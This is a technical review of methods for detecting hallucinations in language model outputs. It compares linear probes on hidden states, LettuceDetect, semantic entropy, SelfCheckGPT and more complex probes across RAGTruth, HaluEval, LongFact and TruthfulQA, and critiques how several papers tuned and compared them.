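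The probe is simpler than LettuceDetect to train, but not to run. Training it sets 513 values and leaves its observer unchanged, so it takes under an hour on one GPU. LettuceDetect required retraining a whole encoder, but the finished detector is much smaller than the observer the probe needs.

### Averaging the two

The probe and LettuceDetect make different mistakes, and averaging them works better than either. Rathmayr and colleagues used

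score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect + 0.55 × probe.

Combining the probe with LettuceDetect-large gives an AUROC of 0.924 and an F1 of 0.820 with the 14B observer, and 0.915 and 0.809 with the 3B observer. With the 14B observer, the AUROC is 0.060 higher than that of LettuceDetect-large alone, which is twice the probe's own gain. Averaged over the three tasks, the combination scores 0.901 and the probe 0.859, so most of the improvement over the probe doesn't depend on pooling the tasks. The combination's predicted probabilities are also closer to the observed error rates, differing by 0.037 on average, compared with 0.073 for the probe and 0.101 for LettuceDetect.

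The authors picked the weights on the test set, where they had already scored about 944 configurations. Equal weights would have given almost the same AUROC but an F1 of 0.804, so the gain in F1 is less secure than the gain in AUROC. To estimate how much choosing on the test set inflated the scores, they repeatedly chose the best of 84 combinations on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. The chosen result was too high by only 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1.

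Other detectors match or beat the combination on F1. RAG-HAT, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on RAGTruth to detect and describe errors, has a published F1 score of 0.839.

Sending only uncertain cases to the probe, to save time, raised AUROC by 0.019 to 0.029 over LettuceDetect-large but lowered the best possible F1 by 0.026 to 0.042. F1 fell because LettuceDetect's scores for the responses not sent to the probe are near 0, while the probe's scores are spread across the middle of the range, so no single cut-off works well for both sets of scores.

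With the 14B observer, running both detectors in sequence takes 279 milliseconds per response. The paper's results give 198 milliseconds, the time the slower detector takes, which is the theoretical total if two GPUs run the detectors in parallel. When the researchers tried this, the two processes slowed each other down, and the total was 1.33 times the slower detector's time. If that ratio holds for these timings, a second GPU reduces the total only to about 263 milliseconds.

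### Regularisation can reverse the result

A probe on the full hidden state did much worse at first:

| Observer | Full hidden state, default penalty | 512 components, default penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.851 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.801 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.786 | 0.888 |

The full-width probes had memorised their training data. The one on the 14B observer scored 0.9995 on the responses it learned from and 0.801 on new ones. The gap between training and test scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.202 for the full-width probes and fell to about 0.01 with 512 components. Anything from 256 to 1,024 components gives nearly the same result.

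Discarding components is one way to keep a probe from memorising, which Rathmayr and colleagues call capacity control. A stronger penalty on large weights is another. Standard logistic regression software chooses the weights that minimise

½ |w|² + C × (total prediction error on the training data).

The first term is the penalty, and *C* sets the weight of the prediction error relative to it. The total error grows with the number of examples, so at the default *C* = 1 the penalty matters less with 15,000 examples than with 500. A smaller *C* gives the penalty more weight.

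Rathmayr and colleagues tried 11 values of *C*, chose the best using only the training data, and retested the full-width probes, which scored 0.886 to 0.900, slightly above the 512-component versions for every observer. The hidden states had therefore contained the information, and the default setting had lowered the probes' scores by about 0.03 to 0.11. They still preferred the projection, because it needs no search and the difference was smaller than the 0.015 margin they had set in advance.

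The default setting would have changed the paper's conclusions. Among the Qwen observers, the largest would have looked the worst instead of the best. LettuceDetect-large, at 0.864, would have beaten all four probes, and a reader could have concluded that a small text model detects errors better than a probe on a large model's hidden states.

Earlier papers may have drawn such conclusions. Chuang and colleagues left the penalty at its default for their hidden-state probes. On marked spans, the gap between training and test scores was 0.080 to 0.175, close to the range for the untuned RAGTruth probes. A tuned penalty would probably have raised the probes' test scores, perhaps enough to erase the 0.055 lead that attention ratios had on summaries.

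This is an inference, because Rathmayr and colleagues did not rerun Lookback Lens. The settings also aren't equivalent, since Chuang and colleagues do not mention standardising the hidden states, and the same *C* has a different effect on inputs of a different scale. Attention ratios might also gain from tuning. They too scored higher in training than in testing, and Frasca and colleagues raised the ratios' within-task AUROC by 0.011 to 0.025 by tuning the penalty. Volodichev and colleagues tuned the penalty for both kinds of input and found little difference between the two.

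The inference is weaker for transfer between tasks, where Lookback Lens had its clearest advantage on eight-token windows. Heavy memorisation could explain why the hidden-state probes did badly there. But Rathmayr and colleagues compared tuned and untuned probes only on RAGTruth, where the training and test responses come from the same tasks and annotators, so their results don't show whether a better penalty also helps on a new task.

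### Responses from different models

RAGTruth's test set has 450 responses from each of six models, and one fitted probe scored them all. The probe column uses the 14B observer.

| Model that wrote the response | Responses with errors | LettuceDetect-large | Probe | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
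| Llama 2 13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average | – | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |

The probe beats LettuceDetect on five of the six models. The figures for the two OpenAI models are the least certain, as GPT-4 made errors in only 42 of its responses. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe's F1 on these two models is about 0.40, because it learned its probabilities from data with far more errors. A service built on a more accurate model would therefore need to choose its own cut-off.

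Each row still combines the three tasks, and each score in the earlier table by task combines the six models. Rathmayr and colleagues do not report scores for each combination of task and model, so a detector could still gain some of its score by recognising the task in this table, or the model that wrote the text in the earlier one.

All six models also contributed training responses. To test whether the probe needs training responses from the model it is checking, the researchers removed one model at a time from the training data. The average AUROC changed by at most 0.004. However, all six models had answered the same prompts, so the training data still contained the test prompts with other models' responses. When the researchers also removed those prompts, the average change was −0.003, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 that reflects variation across the six models.

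Within this dataset, performance therefore seems to drop by at most about 0.02 on a model absent from the training data. But all six models date from 2023, and three are sizes of Llama 2, so when one of those is held out, the training data still includes the other two. A model from 2026 could make different kinds of errors.

Comparing the probe with methods that read the writing model's own internals shows a larger lead than the paper claims. Rathmayr and colleagues describe LUMINA's AUROC of 0.857 as a result for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and conclude that they have not improved on it. In the table published by Yeh and colleagues, that score is for responses from Llama 2 13B, on which the probe gets 0.916. Yeh and colleagues also trained SAPLMA, the small neural network, on each model's hidden state at the last token. These are the AUROCs on the three sets of responses that both papers cover:

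| Responses from | LUMINA | SAPLMA | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.765 | 0.651 | **0.842** |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.857 | 0.834 | **0.916** |
| Mistral 7B | 0.769 | 0.807 | **0.886** |

LUMINA is at a disadvantage here because it doesn't learn from labelled errors. SAPLMA does, and the linear probe still beats it by about 0.08 to 0.19 without any access to the model that wrote the text. But the observer is newer than the writing models and larger than most of them, and the probe averages over all the response's tokens instead of using the last one, so the result doesn't show that an observer's hidden states are better than the writer's own. Rathmayr and colleagues could have settled this for the four open models by training their own probe on those models' hidden states, but they did not.

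The probe depends on the exact observer model rather than the model that wrote the text. It must be used with the same layer, prompt template and numerical precision as in training. When the researchers accidentally mixed precisions during development, AUROC dropped by between 0.02 and 0.16.

### Transfer to HaluEval

Rathmayr and colleagues scored HaluEval's 30,000 examples with probes trained only on RAGTruth. Across the four observers, AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering, 0.682 to 0.804 on dialogue, and 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries.

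The probes may have scored lower on dialogue because their training data, RAGTruth, has none. RAGTruth does have summaries, but the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on summaries from outside it than they did on RAGTruth, so a detector trained on one set of summaries can have trouble with another.

The result on HaluEval's question answering looks better, and Grounding Probes treats it as evidence that the probe has learned more than RAGTruth's annotation rules. This evidence is weak, because Volodichev and colleagues found that the length of a HaluEval answer is almost enough to identify its errors. Longer answers are also more likely to contain errors in RAGTruth, where length gave 0.712 on question answering. A probe that had learned some of this association would score well on HaluEval without checking answers against the document. Comparing answers of similar length, as the paper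 does on RAGTruth, would show how much of the transfer does not depend on length.

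## Long-form answers: one-pass probes against checking many samples

When a model answers closed-book, there is no source document to check against, but an entailment model can still compare several of its answers to the same question. If the model has learned the fact, the answers should agree, and otherwise they are likely to differ. Sampling answers this way avoids the work of labelling errors but requires the model to write extra answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found that a probe ranked errors in long answers much better than sampling did, although they probably did not test the strongest sampling method.

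### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested it more widely in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). They sampled ten answers to each question and used GPT-3.5 to group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.

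In the simplest version, a group's probability *p* is its share of the answers, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p.

Suppose seven of ten answers name one city, two name another and one names a third. The three groups contribute 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

The grouping can go wrong. The researchers asked a model when BSkyB's digital service launched, and it sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method split the answers into two groups and flagged a correct answer.

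The score is also computed for the question rather than for any one answer, so in the city example it is 0.80 whether the user sees the most common answer or the rarest. If a test pairs a true and a false answer to the same question, both get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) used such pairs and attributes the near-chance results of its sampling baselines to this design. A fair comparison has to use answers the model generated itself.

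Farquhar and colleagues did this with six models and five datasets of short questions. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.687 for logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. The probe did even worse when they trained it on a different dataset. Its 400 training questions per dataset may have been enough, since Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, found that probes on short answers improved only modestly beyond 128 to 256 labelled examples. The choice of hidden state may have mattered more, since middle layers worked better than the last layer in several of the earlier comparisons.

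### Splitting a long answer into parts

A long answer can mix true and false claims, so a detector has to score each part. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compare each sentence with other complete responses to the same prompt. In the entailment version, an NLI model reads one sampled response and the sentence, and produces a score for entailment, z_e, and one for contradiction, z_c. These give

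P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's error score is the average over all the samples. If five of 20 samples give 0.9 and the other 15 give 0.1, the score is 0.30.

Manakul and colleagues tested checking against many samples on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written about people and other topics from Wikipedia, sampling 20 more passages for each. The area under the precision-recall curve for finding false sentences was 0.925. GPT-3's own token probabilities, which need no extra passages, scored 0.832 to 0.875. Random scores would get 0.730, because 73% of the sentences contained an error. The study did not include a probe, which would have needed GPT-3's hidden states.

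Semantic entropy is harder to apply to long text. Farquhar and colleagues point out that if the model rewrites a sentence in a biography, the new one may be about the person's family instead of their career. The samples then differ even if the model has all the facts right. They therefore split the biography into claims and, for each claim, have a language model write six questions it could answer. The original model answers each question three times. They add the claim itself to each set of answers, compute the set's semantic entropy, and average over the six questions to score the claim.

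This method ranked errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, in a test on 150 claims from 21 GPT-4 biographies. But GPT-4 had to write about 130 short answers to check each biography, since each biography had about seven claims and each claim needed 18 answers.

### A linear probe on names, dates and citations

Obeso and colleagues asked models for long, detailed answers on topics such as science, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web to check each entity (a name, date, citation or similar detail). The probe scores each token from its hidden state about 95% of the way through the network, and an entity's score is the highest of its tokens' scores. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training encourages a high score on at least one token of a false entity.

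For semantic entropy, they cut the text just before each entity, sampled ten short continuations and had GPT-4.1 group them by meaning. They also tested token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and requires generating no extra text. The table gives AUROC for two Llama models.

| Test set | 8B, token entropy | 8B, semantic entropy | 8B, linear probe | 70B, token entropy | 70B, semantic entropy | 70B, linear probe |
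|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.742 | 0.719 | **0.854** | 0.712 | 0.714 | **0.867** |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.665 | 0.654 | **0.856** | 0.647 | 0.604 | **0.873** |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | **0.938** | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.842 | 0.810 | **0.948** |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.782 | **0.852** | 0.845 | 0.689 | 0.793 | **0.864** |

On long answers, the probe leads semantic entropy by 0.13 to 0.27, even though its training data included no HealthBench answers. In LongFact, with a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, the probe on the 70B model catches 65% of the false ones and semantic entropy catches 39%. On the 8B model, the two methods' scores are much closer for short answers and mathematics. The paper's abstract compares 0.90 with 0.71, but the 0.90 is for a probe trained together with LoRA adapters, which are small additions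 to the language model's weights. The linear probe scores 0.867.

Semantic entropy does no better than token entropy on long answers, even though it uses ten extra continuations for each entity. This may be due to how the method was adapted. After "her books include", ten continuations could name ten real books, which would give high entropy without any error. Farquhar and colleagues wrote questions about each claim to avoid this, but Obeso and colleagues did not test that method. Their continuations also follow everything the model has written so far, including any mistakes. *IUQ* (2026), a newer sampling method, adjusts each claim's score for false claims earlier in the response. The gap between a probe and the best sampling method could therefore be smaller than in the table.

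The labels may also give the probe an advantage, because Claude labelled both the probe's training data and the test data. Claude's labels matched a human annotator's on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate check, Claude found 80.6% of 904 errors that the researchers had planted, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Entities that Claude could not verify were labelled false, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise obscure entities.

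Asking the model directly also takes less compute than sampling many answers. When Obeso and colleagues asked the Llama models whether a sentence of their own contained a hallucination, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on TriviaQA but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers. Training the models on labelled examples to answer this question helped only marginally. Grounding Probes does not compare a probe with a written verdict trained on similar labels. This result is close to that comparison, and it suggests that the probe's lead is not due to labels alone. The researchers acknowledge that a better prompt or training set might have improved the verdicts.

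In *Simple Factuality Probes* (2025), Han and colleagues also compared probes with many-sample methods on long text, using models of up to 405 billion parameters. Srey and colleagues credit that work with establishing that linear probes on hidden states can detect factual errors in long text effectively, but note that it tested transfer only between similar kinds of long-form text.

### Paying in samples or in labels

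| Method | Extra text for each response | Labelled errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, short answer | 10 answers | None |
| Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method for biographies | 18 short answers per claim, plus the questions | None |
| Semantic entropy, Obeso and colleagues' version | 10 short continuations per entity | None |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 20 full responses | None |
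| Linear probe on the writing model | None | Hundreds to thousands of responses |

The sampling methods also need entailment checks. SelfCheckGPT runs 20 for each sentence, or about 160 for one of the GPT-3 passages. A probe on the model that writes the answer needs no extra pass, so it can flag an invented name while the model is still writing.

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance, which would reduce ten answers to about six. Detection gets worse with far fewer samples. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how well agreement between samples identifies errors on psychology questions. Averaged over three models, the AUROC was 0.633 with two samples, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Adding the models' stated confidence to two samples raised the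 AUROC to 0.755, a larger gain than adding six more samples.

A probe's training data has to be labeled only once, but it has to come from suitable text. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 responses from five models. With only 2,000 responses each, linear probes on three other models scored 0.820 to 0.848 on LongFact. Short answers are much easier to label, but probes trained on them scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, however much training data they had. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 lower than probes trained on short ones.

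Srey and colleagues took probes trained only on short-answer benchmarks and tested them on claims from long texts about 500 people, places, works and events. Probes that used compact summaries of the model's internals were competitive with sampling methods, although the results varied between settings. A team could use such a probe until it has labelled its own data.

Labels can also carry over between models. A probe on Mistral Small 24B did about as well when trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B as when trained on Mistral's own text; AUROC differed by at most 0.02. Obeso and colleagues have published their annotated responses, so other teams may not need to pay for the web searches again.

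*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses no human labels. It trains a linear probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high, so it needs sampling only to create the training data. Obeso and colleagues describe these probes as competitive with full semantic entropy but somewhat less accurate. The probes would probably also miss errors that the model repeats every time, which is the main weakness of semantic entropy.

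### Errors that the model repeats

If all ten answers give the same wrong city, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. SelfCheckGPT also misses the error, because every sample supports the false sentence. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover such errors, which a model might learn from a common misconception in its training data.

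Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether other detectors catch self-consistent errors, meaning wrong answers for which 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. They built one test set with only these errors and another with only errors that varied across samples, each with an equal number of correct answers. The probe is Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network, with the layer chosen on validation data. The table gives AUROC averaged over four models and two sets of short questions, SciQ and TriviaQA.

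| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | **0.909** | **0.807** |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors, so the probe's result is more informative. The probe detects repeated errors less well than varying ones, but it still ranks them far better than chance, even after training on a different dataset. On varying errors, a probe trained on the other dataset does about as well as semantic entropy, so most of its advantage over semantic entropy comes from repeated errors.

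That advantage may grow as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many or slightly more errors that repeated across samples. Sampling would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

Tan and colleagues tested a neural network on short answers, so their results do not show that a linear probe catches repeated errors in long text. Obeso and colleagues did not separate repeated errors from varying ones. For their TriviaQA test, they kept only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times, but five wrong answers can all be different.

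A second model can help detect repeated errors, because different models tend to repeat different ones. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. Tan and colleagues therefore added a probe on an observer model and took a weighted average of the two scores. This raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.807 to 0.864 and required one extra pass instead of ten or more new answers.

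## Regularised logistic regression against twelve more complex probes

Tan and colleagues used a small neural network as their probe to detect repeated errors, and many newer detectors are more complex. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that logistic regression is enough. With a strong penalty on large weights, it reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of the more complex methods they tested did better. The evidence is solid for text that a model reads but did not write, but weaker for errors in a model's own answers. It is also weaker on how well the other methods perform, because the researchers had to alter some of them.

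### Paired examples

In a paired-example design, the dataset supplies both correct and incorrect responses, and the model only reads them. Lee and colleagues chose this design to study hidden states without the differences that arise when each model writes its own text. They used 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and dialogue replies from HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848).

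The researchers ran each response through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the probe used the hidden state at the last token. Three models and three datasets make nine conditions, and the scores below are averages over all nine unless stated otherwise. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, so each probe was trained on four fifths of the data.

They describe the folds as stratified, meaning that each has the same proportion of errors. They don't mention keeping all the answers to one question in the same fold. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question, and several correct ones often say nearly the same thing, so some test answers may closely resemble training answers.

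### The mean shift

Let μ0 be the average hidden state of the correct responses and μ1 the average for the errors. The mean shift is the difference:

δ = μ1 − μ0.

If a hidden state had only two numbers, each response would be a dot on a sheet of paper. In this simplified picture, the correct responses form an oval cloud, and the errors form another of about the same shape with a different centre. δ is the arrow from the centre of the correct responses to the centre of the errors. The simplest detector is a linear probe with w = δ, which scores each response by how far its dot lies along the arrow. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used this probe on short true and false statements and called it mass-mean probing.

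| Linear classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Everything except δ | 0.499 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | **0.952** |

Lee and colleagues report that δ alone recovers 78% of the above-chance performance of logistic regression without a penalty:

(0.834 − 0.5) / (0.928 − 0.5) = 0.334 / 0.428 = 0.78.

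The share is 74% when measured against the penalised version. The 0.928 figure is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.950 for the same unpenalised classifier, averaged over the same nine conditions. If 0.950 is right, the penalty barely improved performance here.

The score falls to 0.499 without δ because removing δ gives every example the same position along that direction, which leaves the two classes with the same average. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when two classes have the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower prediction error than one that gives every example the same probability. The fall would happen with any dataset and any labels, so it isn't evidence that the hallucination signal is unusually simple or that it concerns truth.

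### Why the best direction is not δ

Adding the other directions to δ raises AUROC from 0.834 to 0.952, even though they are useless without δ, because the numbers in a hidden state are correlated. Suppose errors average 1 higher than correct responses on the first number and the same on the second, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class, both numbers have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both are higher in more formal text.

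The second number can't separate the classes by itself, but it shows how much of the first is due to formality, and a classifier can subtract that part. Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936, finds the right amount to subtract:

w = Σ⁻¹δ.

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. In the example, its rows are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and Σ⁻¹δ points in the direction (1, −0.8). The class averages are still 1 apart in this weighted sum, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. If the clouds are bell-shaped, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. When plotted, the clouds are long, tilted ovals, and the best dividing line runs roughly along their length instead of at right angles to the arrow.

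Lee and colleagues standardised every number first, so scoring by δ alone amounts to ignoring correlations. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) shows that ignoring them works as well as Fisher's method only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying δ by Σ can change its length but not its direction.

### Estimating Σ from too few examples

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Training on four fifths of TruthfulQA leaves about 3,300 examples to estimate them from. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than dimensions has no inverse. With somewhat more examples the inverse exists, but it greatly magnifies any errors in the estimate. Σ⁻¹ gives huge weights to directions in which the training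 examples happen to vary very little.

Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, prove that the worst-case error rate of Fisher's method approaches one half, or chance level, as the number of dimensions outgrows the number of examples. Ignoring the correlations can then work much better than estimating them.

Ledoit and Wolf's remedy, called shrinkage, mixes the sample covariance matrix *S* with a matrix that has no correlations:

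Σ(shrunk) = (1 − ρ) S + ρ m I.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *m* is the average variance, and ρ is between 0 and 1, with higher values when *S* is less reliable. At ρ = 1 the method uses δ alone. In the two-number example, ρ = 0.5 halves the estimated correlation to 0.4 and gives the direction (1, −0.4), which lies between δ and Fisher's direction.

With shrinkage, Fisher's method scored 0.920. It closes about 73% of the gap between δ alone and penalised logistic regression:

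(0.920 − 0.834) / (0.952 − 0.834) = 0.086 / 0.118 = 0.73.

The classifiers at both ends of the gap are linear, so none of the gap can come from nonlinear structure. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of it comes from the difficulty of estimating Σ rather than from nonlinear structure, but the 73% measures how much correlations help once the estimate of Σ is stable. Measuring the difficulty of estimating Σ would require results for Fisher's method without shrinkage, which they do not report, since the paper's "Fisher" column holds the scores for δ alone.

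The remaining 0.032 may arise because the data in each class are not normally distributed. Statistical tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine conditions, and logistic regression does not assume normality.

A separate experiment is better evidence that a linear classifier is enough for this task. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network with 256 hidden units on the same layer. The network could learn more than a weighted sum, but its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in every condition.

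Whether logistic regression matches the more complex probes depends on the strength of its penalty. On instruction-tuned versions of the models, it scored 0.935 with the software's default of *C* = 1 and 0.957 with a much stronger penalty, *C* = 0.001. A neural network scored 0.950, which is better than logistic regression with the default penalty but worse than with the stronger one. Rathmayr and colleagues had found the same kind of reversal on RAGTruth.

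### Eleven scores for twelve alternatives

Lee and colleagues also designed twelve alternatives to test which parts of the hidden state matter.

| Alternative | What the classifier receives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| NODE-Probe | Hidden states, with layers treated as time steps | 0.890 |
| VocabBridge | 256 numbers from converting the hidden state into word scores | 0.885 |
| Multi-layer concat | Hidden states of three layers, joined | 0.870 |
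| CLDP | One position along a Fisher direction for each of 15 layers | 0.862 |
| MSTP | Changes in length and angle between layers at several spacings | 0.840 |
| CovFisher | Directions in which the two classes' covariances differ most | 0.834 |
| RESIDE | Differences between adjacent layers | 0.810 |
| ICR-Offline | Changes in length and angle between adjacent layers | 0.798 |
| DAFT | Features trained to hide which dataset a response came from | 0.795 |
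| Trajectory shape | 12 numbers describing how vector length changes over the layers | 0.773 |
| LogitFlow | Scores for 256 words in the vocabulary | 0.680 |
| Procrustes | One dataset's hidden states, rotated to match another's | – |
| Logistic regression | One layer's hidden state | **0.952** |

Logistic regression beat eleven of the twelve alternatives here. The other, Procrustes, has no score because it applies only when the training and test datasets differ. Nine of the eleven also end in a logistic regression, but they prepare the input in more complicated ways, and most of them discard much of the hidden state. Their low scores show that this loses information. The scores don't support the paper's broader suggestion that complex architectures often overfit, and Lee and colleagues themselves describe the alternatives as controlled tests rather than competitive detectors.

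A linear classifier on three layers joined together scored 0.870, lower than the same layers scored separately (0.910, 0.941 and 0.934). The joined classifier could have matched any of these scores by setting the weights for the other two layers to zero. Something probably went wrong in fitting it, and the other alternatives may also have been fitted less carefully than the baseline.

### SAPLMA, CLAP and an average of five layers

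The 0.952 comes from the best layer in each condition, chosen after seeing the scores. Lee and colleagues therefore propose LayerMix, which chooses layers using only the training data. It scores a penalised logistic regression on every layer by cross-validation, keeps the best five, trains a probe on each and averages their probabilities:

P(error) = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅) / 5.

The best five are usually adjacent. Scoring and training take about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples, and the trained detector needs no extra pass through the language model.

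| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICR Probe | 0.567 | 0.628 | 0.540 | 0.578 |
| SAPLMA | 0.908 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.919 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Logistic regression, middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
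| LayerMix | **0.942** | **0.962** | **0.957** | **0.954** |

(The paper prints 0.918 for the last layer's average, but its three scores average 0.916.)

LayerMix gains only 0.002 over the best single layer, so its benefit is that nobody has to know in advance which layer is best. Always using the middle layer loses 0.013 but needs no search.

Lee and colleagues suggest that SAPLMA falls short because the task doesn't need a nonlinear classifier. Their own network with 256 units is nonlinear too, however, and it matched logistic regression. The difference between the two networks probably lies in how they were trained. Azaria and Mitchell's original recipe was five passes over the data with no tuning, according to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*

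*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAP, a probe that learns how to combine layers. CLAP takes the last token's hidden state from every layer, compresses each state to 128 numbers and treats the compressed states as a sequence, as if each layer were a word. A small transformer learns how much weight to give each layer, and a linear classifier turns its output into a score. For Llama 7B, CLAP has about 1.1 million trained parameters.

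Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five models' own answers. When all the probes were trained on the models' most probable answers, CLAP's average AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. In Lee and colleagues' test, CLAP also scored higher than the last-layer probe, by 0.012, but lower than a probe on the middle layer. The two papers' results for CLAP are therefore consistent, and the main difference is which simple probe they compare it with.

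In another experiment by Suresh and colleagues, a linear classifier on all the layers joined together did slightly better than CLAP with Llama 7B, scoring 0.831 against 0.820 on TriviaQA and 0.871 against 0.866 on Natural Questions. They argue that CLAP's advantage appears on new kinds of questions. When they tested both detectors on questions about which country a city is in, CLAP matched the linear classifier after training on TriviaQA and led by 0.019 after training on Natural Questions. But that lead is smaller than the variation between training runs, and all four scores were below 0.58.

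CLAP may also have had too little data in the newer comparison. It trails LayerMix by 0.046 on TruthfulQA, the smallest dataset, by 0.022 on FaithDial, and by 0.009 on HaluEval, the largest. Lee and colleagues also used three folds for CLAP and five for the other methods, so CLAP trained on two thirds of the data instead of four fifths.

### ICR Probe and other baselines far below their published scores

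ICR Probe's 0.578 is much less informative. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, designed it to measure whether attention or the feedforward network drives each change to a hidden state. For one token in one layer, let Δx be the change that the layer makes. The method measures how far Δx points towards each token's hidden state x_j:

p_j = Δx · x_j / |x_j|.

Softmax turns these projections into shares. The ICR score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (also used in ReDeEP) between these shares and the attention weights averaged over all heads. A low score means the change follows attention, and a high score suggests it came mostly from the feedforward network. The scores are averaged over the tokens to give one number per layer, and a neural network with fewer than 16,000 trained parameters classifies the list of these numbers.

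Zhang and colleagues tested ICR Probe on three models and four datasets and reported AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 cases and averaged 0.788, compared with 0.763. In Lee and colleagues' table, SAPLMA leads ICR Probe by 0.341. Lee and colleagues explain that they had to adapt methods built to run during generation so that they would work on stored hidden states. Their version of ICR Probe, ICR-Offline, is one of the twelve alternatives and leaves out the attention weights that the original score depends on. It still scored 0.798, which is 0.22 above the table's entry for ICR Probe. These results can't establish that logistic regression beats ICR Probe as Zhang and colleagues built it, and Zhang and colleagues did not test a well-regularised linear probe either.

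Other baselines have the same problem. LLM-Check scored exactly 0.500 on all three datasets, as a detector would if it gave every response the same score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that several methods score below their published results and say they do not dispute those results.

### Truth or wording

A classifier could also separate paired examples by style, because the correct and incorrect responses often have different writers. Lee and colleagues checked one such shortcut, length, which alone gave AUROCs of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial. Removing its effect changed the probe's score by at most 0.003. They did not report a classifier trained on the words alone, the kind of control that Hussain and Kantarcioglu use.

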